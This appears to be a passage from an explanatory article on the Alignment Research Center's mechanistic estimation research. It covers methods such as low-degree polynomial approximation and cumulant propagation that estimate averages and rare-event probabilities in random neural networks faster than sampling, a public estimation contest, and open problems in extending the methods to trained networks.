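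Importance sampling, which treats the network mostly as a black box, did better on all three sizes of network, though both approaches beat plain sampling. It more often samples inputs that seem likely to cause a catastrophe, then corrects for the change. For example, if a token normally appears once in 1,000 inputs but the program puts it in half of them, each catastrophe with that token counts as 1/500 of one. The program used gradients to decide which tokens to favour. ARC then turned to simpler networks for which it could prove results.

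### Random half-spaces

The first of these problems was to estimate how often all k neurons are on at once in a one-layer ReLU network with random weights and no biases. Each neuron is on in a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, so the answer is the share of directions that lie in all k half-spaces.

The Alignment Research Center solves this by adding one half-space at a time. Its algorithm starts with the constant function 1. For each neuron, it multiplies the current function by one that is 1 where the neuron is on and 0 elsewhere, then replaces the product with its best low-degree polynomial approximation. After the last neuron, it computes the polynomial's average exactly. The maximum degree d is the largest whole number for which nᵈ is at most N, where n is the number of inputs and N is the budget in samples. With 1,000 inputs and a budget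 of a million samples, d is 2.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, a May 2026 update, extends this to other problems that involve estimating the average of a product of random factors, such as finding the share of truth assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. The methods match or beat sampling up to logarithmic factors on half-spaces and 3-SAT. They are further behind on the permanent, a sum of products of matrix entries, for random matrices of 0s and 1s. The 2025 post had listed permanents of matrices of 1s and −1s among the solved problems, but the update calls that case trivial.

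The 3-SAT result also shows that an estimate of an average can fall far short of a proof. A random formula with 1,000 variables and 3,000 clauses has about 10¹²⁷ satisfying assignments in expectation, but their expected share of all assignments is only about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. Any feasible number of samples would almost certainly find none, so an estimator that returned 0 would match sampling.

### Cumulant propagation

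For deeper networks, ARC uses cumulant propagation, which passes cumulants, numbers that describe the distribution of values, from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure departures from a Gaussian.

The simplest case is the two-neuron network from the beginning, which computes a = max(0, x₁ − x₂), b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = a + b. Suppose the inputs are now independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Then x₁ − x₂ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, and a standard formula gives 0.564 as the average of a. Similarly, x₁ + x₂ − 1 is Gaussian with mean −1 and variance 2, so the average of b is 0.200. The average of y is therefore 0.764, calculated without running the network. This average is not enough to determine whether y ever exceeds 1.5.

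This calculation is exact because the sums inside the neurons are Gaussian. In the next layer they would not be, because ReLU outputs are not Gaussian. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, handle this with an approximation. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a feedforward network whose layers are fully connected. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K:

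1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs. For independent standard Gaussians, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
2. At each weight matrix, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums. This step is exact if the incoming cumulants are.
3. At each activation function, approximate the function by polynomials and use them to estimate the cumulants of its outputs, leaving out the terms that matter least.
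4. At the output, return the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated averages.

The third step works well for pairs of different neurons but badly for a neuron paired with itself. If two standard Gaussian sums have correlation ρ, the covariance of their ReLU outputs is

ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + smaller terms.

In a random network of width n, the correlation between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, or 1/16 for 256 neurons. Keeping only the first term then gives a covariance about 2% too low. But a neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, where ρ = 1, and the first term gives 0.25 instead of 0.341. This error doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore separately calculate cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once, by also approximating powers of the activation function. When they removed this correction and a related one, the algorithm's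 error stopped falling with width.

### Results on random networks

For networks of fixed depth with random Gaussian weights, Wu and colleagues prove that cumulant propagation can be about n times faster than sampling, where n is the network's width. To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and their fastest algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof requires polynomial activation functions, so it does not directly cover ReLU. It also requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n² but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The error is averaged over random weights, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any particular network.

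The experiments used ReLU networks. At width 256 and equal numbers of arithmetic operations, the best versions of the algorithms had an error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times smaller for networks with four. With eight layers, they were less accurate than sampling once K reached 4. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling even where they need fewer operations, because nobody has optimised the code for the hardware.

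The rare-event results are closest to ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, so that the averages became small probabilities. The algorithm used about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with that many runs is useless for probabilities far below 1 in 5,695, but the algorithm had a relative error under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, or about two in a million. It outperformed the other methods until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

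Depth is the main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width, and the constant depends on K. At width 256, L/n rises from 1/128 with two hidden layers to 1/8 with 32.

In 2026, ARC launched a public contest to improve the algorithms, acknowledging that its own algorithms break down as networks get deeper. Contestants may use sampling, but ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithm to avoid it. But AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in the first phase, on networks 256 wide and 32 deep, tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers made the second phase's networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Submissions close on 17 October 2026.

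jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, summarises the contestants' own reports with help from a language model, so its figures are less reliable than published results. One team reportedly cut the error of third-order cumulant propagation by 77% at layer 32. The remaining error was still 7.94 times that of a sampling method that spreads its inputs evenly. The cumulant method used far less computation, but it also did worse on the contest's score, which adjusts for cost.

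### From random networks to trained ones

None of the solved problems needs an explanation, because networks with independent random weights have no special structure to explain. The results show that reasoning from weights can beat sampling, but not whether trained networks have short explanations or whether an algorithm can find them. ARC compares these results to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update an explanation after each step of gradient descent.

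Training can make cumulant propagation inaccurate by making high-order cumulants important. Suppose a and b are independent random values, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and c is their product. All three average 0 and every pair has covariance 0, but the product abc is always 1. An estimator that tracked only means and covariances would predict an average of 0 for abc. In a wide random network such three-way relationships are weak, but gradient descent could strengthen one that lowers the loss. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 166 million sets of three, so tracking them all would take a lot of computation, whereas an explanation could include only the few that matter.

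The Alignment Research Center has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and gradient descent trains only the second. The Center wants an estimator that matches sampling for every setting of the second layer, on average over the first. Before the final activation function, the network's output is close to a polynomial in the inputs. The explanation would list the polynomial's coefficients, which the Center believes an algorithm could learn during training. The estimator would then have to sum an infinite series built from those coefficients. Brute force works if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but in 2025 the Center was still looking for a faster method for more moderate widths. No paper with a full solution seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

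Wu and colleagues also tried training a network on mechanistic estimates. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using gradient descent on the estimated average error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable once the smaller network was no longer random.

One idea for larger networks is to use a compressed description of the weights as the explanation. If a network's weights repeat a pattern, a short program can generate them, and what remains might be random enough for methods like cumulant propagation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it is unclear whether an algorithm could learn such a description as fast as the network learns its weights. ARC has since said that the idea probably doesn't work in its original form. A network might begin by applying a one-way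 function to its own weights, and a short description of the weights would then give little information about the values the network goes on to use.

Even if explanations exist, finding them may take too much compute. The "train and explain" version lets the explaining algorithm run for any constant multiple of the training time. A factor of 100 would satisfy the principle but be impractical for the largest models. The principle is also extremely ambitious because it covers every architecture and training algorithm. Wu and colleagues point out that it would imply a way to predict how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of the networks' strategies.

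The algorithms so far need an exact description of the input distribution, such as a Gaussian, and nobody has one for photographs or text. The Alignment Research Center suggests using a generative model that turns random numbers into realistic inputs, and treating this generator as part of the network. The generator is also a trained network, so the estimator would need an explanation of it too.
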